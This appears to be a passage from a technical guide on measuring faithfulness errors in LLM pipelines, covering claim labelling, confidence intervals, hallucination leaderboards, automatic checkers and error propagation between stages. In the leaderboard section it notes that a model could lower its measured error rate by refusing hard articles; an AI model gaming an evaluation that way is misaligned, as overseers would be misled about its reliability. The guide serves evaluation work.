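Discussion is a good way to settle disputes, because often one labeller has overlooked a sentence. Deng and colleagues resolved disagreements this way when three graduate students checked their automatic evaluation of book summaries. But the more confident person may win the discussion. Bao and colleagues told annotators to keep their labels if they were sure, and a third labeller can settle any disputes that remain. When several disputes are about the same question, the labelling rule is at fault, and the auditor should rewrite it and relabel every claim it affects.

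Ding and colleagues added more safeguards. Their annotators trained on standard examples, passed a quiz on hard ones, and recorded each step of the decision tree so that software could reject a label that didn't follow from the steps. Five language models then judged the sentences outside the borderline classes, and the annotators rechecked any sentence where a model's judgement differed from theirs. A colleague still had to correct "dozens of annotation errors", according to the paper. Two dozen errors in 2,044 labels would be 1.2%. That is small compared with the 32% of Qwen3 8B's sentences that were unfaithful, but it is more than a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3%.

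Labellers also shouldn't know which model or version produced an output. Both teams used software that highlights relevant passages. It saves time but helps less with fabricated claims, because the labeller has to establish that no passage supports them.

### Labels for a whole text

Labelling each summary as a whole takes much less work than labelling every claim in it. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether the whole-summary labels in four published collections follow that rule. They had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge each sentence. They then combined the sentence labels in two ways, by taking the lowest, which represents the strict rule, and by taking the average, which represents an annotator who accepts a summary because most of it is right.

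The correlations below are for Qwen3 32B, the most accurate of the five models. The last two columns cover summaries that were labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. One annotator reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

| Collection | Correlation with lowest label | Correlation with average | "Faithful" summaries faulted by all five models | Faulted sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
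|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average fitted the existing labels better than the lowest label did for all five models, but on the other two collections it did so for only three. One false alarm changes the lowest label completely and the average only slightly, so a model's mistakes alone could produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against hand-labelled sentences and calculated that the models' error rates, at most 29%, were too low to explain the pattern.

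HaluEval has the clearest gap, but Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about people. The evidence that people average therefore comes mainly from AggreFact-Other. The manual review is more persuasive. It confirmed 61 of the 78 faulted sentences as unfaithful, so labels for whole texts do leave real errors unmarked. It can't show whether annotators noticed these errors and forgave them or never saw them.

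Either way, the remedy is to have people label the parts and then compute the label for the whole in code. The parts should be claims rather than sentences, because Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared sentence labels with judgments of the smaller claims inside each sentence.

### Scoring the running example

Each stage needs its own unit and its own denominators, and the auditor compares every stage with the source text.

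| Stage | Unit | Precision: share of these that the source supports | Recall: share of these that the output contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Event | Events recorded | Events the task requires |
| Role assignment | Filled slot | Slots filled | Actors and roles the source gives |
| Causal linking | Directed link | Links output | Links in the reference set |
| Paraphrase | Claim | Claims written | Required facts |

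The faulty output from the pier passage contains four causal links: closure to collapse, corrosion to collapse, collapse to injury, and delay to refusal. The passage states three: corrosion to collapse, collapse to injury, and refusal to delay.

| Score | Direction counts | Direction ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Recall | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

If direction is ignored, the reversed link counts as correct and recall rises to 3 of 3. If the reference set also included the implied link from the collapse to the refusal, recall would be 2 of 4 when direction counts and 3 of 4 when it is ignored, even though the model's output is the same.

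Under both versions, the link from corrosion to the collapse counts as correct even though it has lost the hedge "may". If a link also had to express the same certainty as the source text, only the link from the collapse to the injuries would pass, and precision would be 1 of 4. Precision for the same four links can therefore be 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on what counts as correct.

The output scores even better on the Causal Hallucination Rate, which is accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs. Three of the passage's 15 event pairs are causal, and the output links all three, for an accuracy of 100%. It also links one of the 12 non-causal pairs, the closure and the collapse, for an accuracy of 91.7%. The rate is therefore 8.3 points, close to the ideal of zero. It doesn't reflect the reversed link because it doesn't account for direction. Marking the reversed pair as wrong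 wouldn't fix this, because accuracy on causal pairs would drop to 66.7% and the rate to −25 points, which would suggest that the pipeline links too few events.

The missing actors lower only one of these scores, actor recall, which is 2 of 5. A single overall score would have to weigh such omissions against wrong links, so it is better to report the scores separately.

### How uncertain the rate is

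Suppose the labellers check 300 claims and settle on 12 errors. The error rate in the sample is 4.0%, but another sample of 300 would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For small rates the Wilson interval is a good choice:

> Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

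Here p is the observed rate (0.04), n is the number of claims (300) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 2.3% to 6.9%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.8% to 6.2%, but it fails when a sample has no errors, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for no errors in 300 claims is 0% to 1.3%.

These formulas assume that the claims are independent, and claims from one document usually aren't. A wrong merge of two actors can spoil every later claim about either, and a badly scanned or confusing report can spoil many claims at once. Twenty-five claims from one document therefore say less about the pipeline than 25 claims from different documents. A standard correction divides the number of claims by a "design effect":

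> Design effect = 1 + (claims per document − 1) × correlation between claims in the same document

The table applies this to 12 errors in 300 claims, with an assumed correlation of 0.1.

| Where the 300 claims come from | Equivalent number of independent claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 documents, one claim each | 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 100 documents, three claims each | 250 | 2.2% to 7.2% |
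| 12 documents, 25 claims each | 88 | 1.5% to 10.4% |

Spreading the claims over more documents gives a narrower interval for the same number of labels, but a labeller has to read more source text. The correlation for a real pipeline is unknown until someone has labelled some documents, but an auditor can avoid estimating it by resampling. Software draws whole documents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate, and does this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling works poorly with a dozen documents, which is another reason to sample more.

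The sample size should depend on the error rate the auditor expects. Deng and colleagues chose a sample size that gave a margin of error of at most five percentage points, which is adequate for showing that an automatic evaluation agrees with experts more than 90% of the time. For a pipeline with an error rate near 4%, that margin is too wide to be useful because it is larger than the rate itself. Estimating the rate to within two points takes about 370 independent claims, and estimating it to within one point takes about 1,500.

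Intervals of this kind don't include the labellers' uncertainty. In the earlier example, the error rate could move from 2% to 6% depending only on how disputes were settled, and labelling more claims wouldn't have narrowed that range.

### Why published rates differ

Published error rates for similar models run from a few per cent to well over half. Much of the spread comes from the unit. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the share of 25-claim documents with at least one error is:

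> 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

A developer could truthfully advertise the same system as 98% accurate, while a critic could say that two in five of its reports contain an error. In practice, errors cluster, which lowers the share of reports affected. If each faulty report had five errors, only 10% of reports would be affected.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting sentences rather than summaries explains only part of the gap between two reported error rates. Ding and colleagues found that 3% of its sentences were unfaithful, while Bao and colleagues found unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries. The two teams judged largely the same text, because Ding and colleagues took their documents and older summaries from *FaithBench* and labelled them again. Summaries in the newer set average five sentences, so a 3% sentence rate would put an error in about 14% of them if errors were independent. The remaining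 gap must come from what the annotators counted as an error and from the passages that Ding and colleagues removed, including those that contradicted themselves.

The task matters as much. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% had at least one significant issue, which the companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines as one that could materially mislead the user.

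The 45% counts answers with any significant issue, not just false statements. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. At least 25% of all answers, more than half of those counted in the 45%, therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold for "significant". The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of answers had a problem of some kind.

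Some of these faults closely resemble errors that occur in a pipeline. ChatGPT attributed the fall in the American stock market in April 2025 to escalating tariffs, but the evaluator said the cause was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April. Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated the tariffs as fact, losing the attribution. That might not have counted as an error under Ding and colleagues' rule on quotations.

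Other faults have no counterpart in a pipeline, because an assistant has to find its own sources. The toolkit's examples include Perplexity attaching 19 links to an answer that used three of them. Copilot told a Canadian evaluator that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden joined in 2024. A pipeline given that story should report the same thing, and an auditor checking faithfulness to the source would mark it correct.

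The study's answers are also far from independent. Each organisation put the same 30 core questions to all four assistants, and these questions produced roughly 2,600 of the answers. That is enough to compare the assistants on those questions, but 30 topics are few for estimating a rate across news in general.

Leaderboards give every model the same task but use software instead of people to grade the results. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise and has its detector score every summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do, so the detector's mistakes directly affect the rate. When the company introduced this set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5,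 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models released since then may rank differently.

Those rates were much higher than on the previous leaderboard because the new set has longer and more technical texts, including an electronics manual, not because the models had become worse. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. Counting whole summaries rather than individual claims probably contributes to the rise with length. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary, with more claims that could be wrong.

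How refusals are counted can also change the ranking. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could lower its error rate by refusing the hard ones. To guard against this, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised and limited its list of the 25 best models to those that summarised at least 95%.

The table sets the four kinds of figure side by side.

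| Rate | Unit | Task | Grader | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, GPT-5 (Ding and colleagues) | Sentence | Summarise a passage | Two graduate students | Contradicted or fabricated |
| 39%, GPT-4o (Bao and colleagues) | Summary | Summarise a passage chosen to be difficult | Two or three annotators | Any unwanted hallucination |
| 45%, four assistants (EBU) | Answer | Answer a news question using the web | Journalists | Anything that could materially mislead |
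| 13.6%, Gemini 3 Pro (Vectara) | Summary | Summarise an article, sometimes a very long one | A detection model | A score below 0.5 |

None of these numbers can be used as the error rate of an event pipeline, and ranking systems by them doesn't show which is more faithful. A leaderboard can help a builder choose which models to try. To compare two of them, the builder should run both on the same labelled documents, so that neither looks worse because it was given harder ones, and count the claims that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

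## Choosing and testing an automatic checker

Labelling a few hundred claims by hand measures one version of a pipeline and has to be repeated when the builder changes a prompt or a model. An automatic checker, a program or model that decides whether output is faithful to its source, can check every document and every new version. But its mistakes affect the measured error rate, so an auditor has to find out which errors it misses and how often it raises false alarms.

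### How the main kinds of checker work

An entailment model estimates the probability that a statement follows from a source text. Many of these models accept only short texts, so the checker splits a long source into chunks and the language model's output into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages these scores or takes the lowest. Output that scores below a threshold, often 0.5, counts as unfaithful.

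Splitting the source into chunks can make a checker wrongly flag claims that draw on distant passages. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran the same checker on whole documents and on chunks of about 500 words. When a claim's wording was spread over several chunks, chunking changed the verdict to "unsupported" in more than 10% of cases on eight of 11 datasets. It changed the verdict to "supported" in less than 5% of cases.

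*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) got better results on several sets of long documents by splitting the source along its own structure and giving more weight to sentences more likely to contain errors, such as those with several clauses. That weighting may not help with causal errors, because single-clause sentences made up 23% of the sentences with a discourse-link error, the same share as among correct sentences. They made up 10% of the sentences with an entity error.

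An entailment model should flag the fabricated link, the reversed link and the lost hedge in the faulty output, because the pier passage supports none of them. It will not flag the missing actors. Shared wording can also mislead it. Godbole and Jia tested five checkers, including two GPT models, on summaries and long answers. The checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. The reversed link is therefore the most likely of the three errors to pass, because it reuses nearly all the passage's words.

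A question-based checker picks out phrases in the output and writes a question that each one answers. A model then answers the question from the source, and the checker compares that answer with the phrase. "What led to the collapse?" gives "the closure of Pier 4" from the faulty output, but "corrosion" or no answer from the passage, which exposes the fabricated link. "What prompted the union to refuse?" can also expose the reversed link. "What weakened the crane?" is likely to give "corrosion" both times, so the checker misses the lost hedge. It also misses the missing actors, because it only writes questions about phrases in the output.

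The questions can also contain the output's errors. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, give the example of a summary that wrongly said a man had died of measles. One question generated from it asked what had been opened "into the death of a man who died of measles". A mismatch in the answers would not show whether the summary was wrong about the inquest or the measles.

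Claim-splitting checkers have a language model break the output into short statements, then use an entailment model or a second language model to check each one. For example, "The closure of Pier 4 led to the collapse" should fail and "The collapse injured three dockworkers" should pass, so a reviewer can see where the error is. This design can catch the fabricated link, the reversed link and the lost hedge if the splitter keeps the causal and hedging words, but it does not catch the missing actors.

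An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the source, the output and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It should catch the fabricated link, and the lost hedge if the instructions mention certainty. It is less reliable at catching reversed links and, as the tests on clinical notes showed, omissions.

### One question for each role

QASemConsistency, the method that Cattan and colleagues propose, also uses questions and answers, but it checks each pair directly against the source instead of generating a second answer. It has four steps:

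1. Find every verb and event noun in the output.
2. For each one, write a question and answer for every role the output fills, such as "Who closed something? The port authority."
3. Decide whether the source supports each pair.
4. Divide the number of supported pairs by the total.

The questions refer to the other participants as "someone" or "something", so each pair tests only one role. The table shows the method applied to the first sentence of the faulty output: "The closure of Pier 4 led to the collapse of a crane weakened by corrosion, injuring three dockworkers."

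| Event word | Question | Answer in the output | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closure | What did someone close? | Pier 4 | Yes |
| led | What led to something? | The closure of Pier 4 | No |
| led | What did something lead to? | The collapse of a crane | Yes |
| collapse | What collapsed? | A crane | Yes |
| weakened | What did something weaken? | A crane | No |
| weakened | What weakened something? | Corrosion | No |
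| injuring | Whom did something injure? | Three dockworkers | Yes |
| injuring | What injured someone? | The collapse of a crane | Yes |

The score is 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. The second "led" row is debatable because the passage gives only a possible cause of the collapse, and a stricter labeller would give 4 ÷ 8. A single label for the whole sentence would have been "unsupported", which wouldn't show that the injuries were reported correctly. No row covers who closed the pier, because the output doesn't include that information.

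The score gives every role the same weight, which understates causal errors. The second sentence of the faulty output reverses cause and effect, but most of its pairs are correct, such as "Who refused to do something? The union". Only "What prompted someone to do something? Shipping delays" is clearly wrong. An auditor who cares about causes should report the pairs for causal words separately.

People found the pairs fairly easy to judge. Crowd workers labelled 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search-engine answers, and their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. Pagnoni and colleagues reported 0.58 for whole sentences, though on different texts. For 27% of the event words, the source supported some of the pairs but not others.

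The workers also faulted ten news summaries that earlier annotators had passed, and Cattan and colleagues confirmed errors in seven of them. One summary said the United States had suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the article said the talks were meant to sustain the ceasefire.

Automating the method adds two sources of error. The model that writes the question-answer pairs reached an F1 of 76% for verbs and 72% for nouns, so some roles get no question or a wrong one. GPT-4o then judged the pairs with a balanced accuracy of 75.7% to 82.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported items that a checker passes and the share of unsupported items that it flags, so guessing scores 50%. A pipeline that stores event records can avoid the first error, because a slot such as "who closed: port authority" is already a question and an answer.

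### What claim splitting can lose

A splitter could turn "Shipping delays then prompted the union to refuse to work near the site" into the two claims "Shipping was delayed" and "The union refused to work near the site". The passage supports both claims, but splitting the sentence removes the reversed causal link before checking begins.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose three tests for a splitter.

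- **Entailment.** Each claim must follow from the text it came from. Both claims about the union pass. The test would catch a splitter that turned "may have contributed" into "contributed", which could make a checker flag output that was faithful.
- **Coverage.** The evaluator lists the pieces of information in the original sentence and looks for each one in the claims. "The delays prompted the refusal" is missing, so this test can reveal the lost link.
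- **Decontextualisation.** Each claim must keep the context that affects whether it is true. "It collapsed two days later" could refer to the crane or the pier.

People often disagree about how much context is enough, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding more would change the verdict. A model writes a fuller version of the claim, and a fact-checking system searches for evidence on both versions. In one of their examples, a podcast guest named John Smith supports government regulations in a discussion of electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could be judged false because he opposes regulation of healthcare. An auditor with a fixed source can skip the search and check both versions against that source.

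The table compares four splitters on answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. All four used GPT-4o, and Claimify is the researchers' own method. The last column gives the share of claims that had enough context by this test, which used Google to find evidence.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information covered | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
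| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore had the best entailment score but lost nearly half of the checkable information, so the entailment score alone is a poor guide. Claimify sets aside any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from context. Those sentences go unchecked, so an auditor should count them.

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) suggests a simpler test for lost information, joining the claims back together and checking whether they entail the original. For example, "Shipping was delayed. The union refused to work near the site" does not entail that one prompted the other. But Huang trained the model for this test on examples that had lost whole claims, so it may not detect a missing "because".

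Splitting a statement into separate claims before checking it has little effect on overall accuracy. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the statements given to ten checkers, and no checker's average score changed by more than half a point. Most of those statements were single sentences, which left little to split. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on summaries. The best small checker averaged 73.5% on whole summaries and 71.2% on separate claims, while some weaker ones did better with claims. The main reason to split is therefore to show a reviewer where the error is.

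### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

Researchers often compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The claims come from texts such as news summaries, meeting summaries and search-engine answers. The public leaderboard ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy.

*FaithLens*, from December 2025, describes an 8-billion-parameter checker that explains each verdict. Its training rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that helped an untrained model reach the correct verdict. FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 items cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

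*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 79.51% on the full test set of 29,320 claims, compared with 79.45% for the best published system. The two are effectively tied, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%. GauntletScore asks commercial models from different companies about each part of a claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule, which counts a contradiction only if two models agree.

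Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, funded the study, and its founders wrote it. They finalized the system before running the test and released its verdict on every claim, but they keep the code, the prompts and the names of the models secret. They also switched off the part of the system that checks causal claims, so the result doesn't measure how well that part works.

FaithLens's higher score doesn't show that it is the better checker, because Si and colleagues used a different measure, added another dataset and tested on a cleaned version of the benchmark. The cleaning alone raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7% to 85.4% macro-F1 in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which produced the cleaned data.

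Seo and colleagues began with 1,749 items from 14 collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked every item, and other models assessed the reasoning whenever a verdict differed from the human label. People then inspected the 344 items that were left. They judged 159 to be ambiguous, the original label wrong in 117 and the model wrong in 68. At least 9.1% of all the items were ambiguous and at least 6.7% were mislabelled. In one ambiguous item, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

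The true shares may be higher, because nobody inspected items on which all four models agreed with the label. This selection could also favour checkers that reason like those four models. Still, the corrections moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second to fifth of nine. A difference of a point or two on the original benchmark is therefore a weak reason to prefer one checker over another.

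Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a checker more often rejects supported claims or passes unsupported ones. GauntletScore passed 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, passed 89.1% and caught 66.6%, yet its balanced accuracy was less than two points lower. The component would suit a team that can't review many false alarms, while an auditor looking for errors would prefer the full system.

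The most relevant part of the benchmark for a pipeline that writes several sentences is AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries in which people labelled each summary as a whole. GauntletScore had the best published result on this set, 76.45%, but detected only 33 of the 57 unfaithful summaries. It correctly classified 15 summaries that the component model got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time.

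### Giving a judge labelled examples

FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of deliberately difficult summaries, has ten summaries of each article. Tamber and colleagues used it to develop FaithJudge for Vectara, the company behind the hallucination leaderboard. To assess a summary, FaithJudge gives an LLM judge the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the errors people marked in them.

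With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without them, its best result was 68.8%, the highest of any model tested. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 clearly unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. Those figures leave out the 151 borderline summaries, which people had labelled "benign" or "questionable". FaithJudge flagged 72 of them.

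Part of FaithJudge's gain may come from models making the same mistake when they summarise the same article, in which case the prompt already contains the answer. That would not help with a new document, which has no labelled summaries. FaithJudge is better suited to a fixed test set, where people label the output of a few pipeline versions once and the judge uses those labels to assess later versions.

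Examples from other documents can help too. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples and used the same set for every item, which improved 11 of the 12 language models tested. A builder can write similar examples from disputes during labelling, such as whether an implied causal link counts as supported.

### Which errors checkers miss

Bai and colleagues planted one error of a known type in each of a set of summaries. GPT-5 had difficulty classifying these test cases, but a checker can notice an error without naming its type correctly. Noticing the error matters more for most audits, so the table counts the planted errors that each model passed as error-free after seeing one worked example. InFi-Checker is the researchers' own checker, here based on Qwen3 8B.

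| Planted error | Cases | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Entity | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Circumstance | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coreference | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed link | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Out of article | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general-purpose models passed between 37% and 60% of the reversed links but hardly any predicate errors. With only 30 cases, GPT-4o's 60% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%, but the gap between error types is still too large to be chance. GPT-4o flagged 12 reversed links but labelled none of them correctly, calling half of them circumstance errors. A reviewer given that label might look for a wrong date. The test cases include reversals of time order as well as of cause and effect, so they don't give a separate rate for causal links.

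InFi-Checker missed only one reversed link, but its training data contained errors made in the same way. Two versions of it correctly named close to 90% of the planted link errors, but only 14.5% and 16.7% of those in FRANK, where people labelled errors that models made naturally. Bai and colleagues explain that the FRANK figures understate the checker's ability, because a summary can contain several errors and the checker tends to name only one. The drop is still large enough to suggest that InFi-Checker partly learned to recognise how the researchers planted their errors.

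Causal links therefore need a separate check that asks about each link in both directions and compares the answers with the record.

### Testing a checker with planted errors

An auditor can run a similar test on the pipeline's own documents:

1. Choose statements that people have confirmed as faithful.
2. Copy each one and make a single change of a known type.
3. Make other copies with harmless rewordings.
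4. Have someone confirm that each change had the intended effect.
5. Run the checker on all the versions, in random order.
6. For each type of change, report the share of copies that the checker flagged.

| Change | Statement given to the checker | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shipments were delayed because the union refused to work near the site. | Pass |
| Harmless rewording | The union's refusal to work near the site held up shipments. | Pass |
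| Reversed link | The union refused to work near the site because shipments were delayed. | Flag |
| Fabricated link | The closure of Pier 4 caused the crane to collapse. | Flag |
| Lost hedge | The regulator said corrosion contributed to the collapse. | Flag |
| Missing actor | Pier 4 was closed on Monday. | Flag, if the task requires the actor |

The harmless rewordings matter because a checker that relies on shared wording may reject the second statement and accept the third. A checker that flags everything would catch every planted error, so the test needs faithful statements as well.

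Success with planted errors doesn't guarantee success with natural ones, as the results for InFi-Checker show, so a planted-error test is most useful for ruling checkers out. A checker that accepts most of the reversed links as correct in a test this simple is unlikely to do well on longer and less obvious ones.

### Correcting the checker's count

To estimate a pipeline's error rate, the auditor also needs natural errors. People label a random sample of real output, and the auditor compares their labels with the checker's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. The share of all claims it flags depends on both:

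> Flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Rearranging this gives the error rate. Suppose the checker has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and flags 14% of a new batch:

> Error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
>
> = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 6.2%

The true error rate is less than half the flag rate. The table shows what this would mean for 10,000 claims.

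| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 461 | 154 | 615 |
| Sound claims | 939 | 8,446 | 9,385 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 461 of the 1,400 flags, about a third, are correct, and the checker misses 154 wrong claims. A pipeline that deleted every flagged claim would remove about two sound claims for each wrong one.

The same arithmetic affects published rates. In a leaderboard table from October 2026 that Hobbs and Hinson cite, Vectara's detector flagged between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries by the latest xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. A hypothetical detector with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report roughly those two figures for models with true error rates of 2% and 20%. False alarms can therefore make a very good model look much closer to a poor one.

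When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the 90% specificity comes from a test on 300 sound claims, in which the checker wrongly flagged 30. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 7.1% to 13.9%. Across that range, the corrected error rate runs from almost zero to about 10%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. The formula can also give a negative rate, which means the checker's specificity on the new batch is higher than the estimate.

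Labelling some flagged and some passed claims from the new batch usually gives a better estimate:

> Error rate = flag rate × share of flagged claims that are wrong + (1 − flag rate) × share of passed claims that are wrong
>
> = 0.14 × 33% + 0.86 × 1.8% ≈ 6.2%

With 150 independent labels in each group, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, compared with nearly three for 300 claims drawn without regard to the flags. Sampling from each group also doesn't depend on the checker performing as it did on earlier documents.

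That assumption often fails. Godbole and Jia found that two checkers had the same balanced accuracy on interview summaries, but one underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and the other overestimated it by 11.2. For checkers that output a score, they reduced such errors by adjusting the threshold on a labelled set to bring the flag rate as close as possible to the true error rate. Misses and false alarms then cancel out in the total, but an individual flag may still be wrong.

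A change to the pipeline can also make the correction outdated. If a new prompt prevents predicate errors but causes more reversed links, a checker like GPT-4o will miss a larger share of the errors. The flag rate could then fall while the true error rate stayed the same, so the auditor should label a new sample after any change that could alter the mix of errors.

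## How errors pass between stages and where to check for them

A developer can run a checker on the final text, on the output of each stage, or on both. Checking only the final text takes less work, but by then later stages may have built on an early error and reworded it so much that the reader can't tell where it began.

### One wrong entry and what follows from it

Suppose the extractor guesses that the crane collapsed at Pier 4, although the pier passage doesn't say where it stood.

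| Stage | Output | State of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Closure, at Pier 4, on Monday. Collapse, at Pier 4, on Wednesday. | One slot is wrong, and no words in the passage support it. |
| Causal linking | The closure caused the collapse. | Two events at the same place, two days apart, look connected, so the model links them. |
| Paraphrase | The closure of Pier 4 led to the collapse of a crane. | The sentence no longer places the crane anywhere. The wrong entry has gone, but the link that grew from it remains. |

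An auditor who reads only the faulty output sentence will probably blame the linking stage and rewrite its prompt, while the extractor keeps supplying wrong places.

No later stage can repair the entry without the source passage. If a second news item did put the crane on Pier 4, the extractor would produce the same record from both items. The linking stage would then receive identical input in both cases, and even a better model couldn't determine which item the record came from. Without the source, a model can only check whether a record is consistent and plausible, and this incorrect record passes both checks.

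*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows that a later stage can detect a problem without the pipeline correcting it. Rahman ran GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on consumer complaints, using either clean evidence or evidence that he had compressed, partly removed or made contradictory. One stage made a decision, a second audited it, and a third handled problem cases. With damaged evidence, the stages succeeded less often, but their output was at least as likely to have the required format, so checking only the format would have missed the decline. The audit stage detected the damage in every correctly formatted case, yet the third stage recovered none of them. The scores came from the model's own assessments in a single run, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

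### The snowball experiment

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured what happens to errors as they move through a four-stage pipeline. The first stage extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each later stage received only the previous stage's text. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first stage's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

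In one example, the first stage gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the second uses the wrong figure to calculate an increase of 8.3%. The third attributes the increase to "supply chain disruptions", a cause it invented. The reviewer then approves the report because it is internally consistent.

GPT-4o and a simple program each checked the text for the planted errors after every stage. GPT-4o had no access to the correct figures, while the program compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

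| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection rates fall partly because each stage disguises the errors further, which is the explanation Singh and Pawar give, and partly because later stages leave some of the wrong figures out. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a checker couldn't find because the figure was no longer there. In a second version of the pipeline, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report when no checks were run. But a wrong number can disappear and leave its consequences behind, as the wrong place did in the pier example. The detection rates don't separate errors that disappeared from errors that became harder to see.

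Stronger models found more of the errors in the first stage's output, and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of them. All the models tested on this output found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, presumably because a large change to a percentage more often looks absurd. The researchers don't report how often these models raised false alarms, so the detection rates are hard to interpret.

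### Testing the case for early checks

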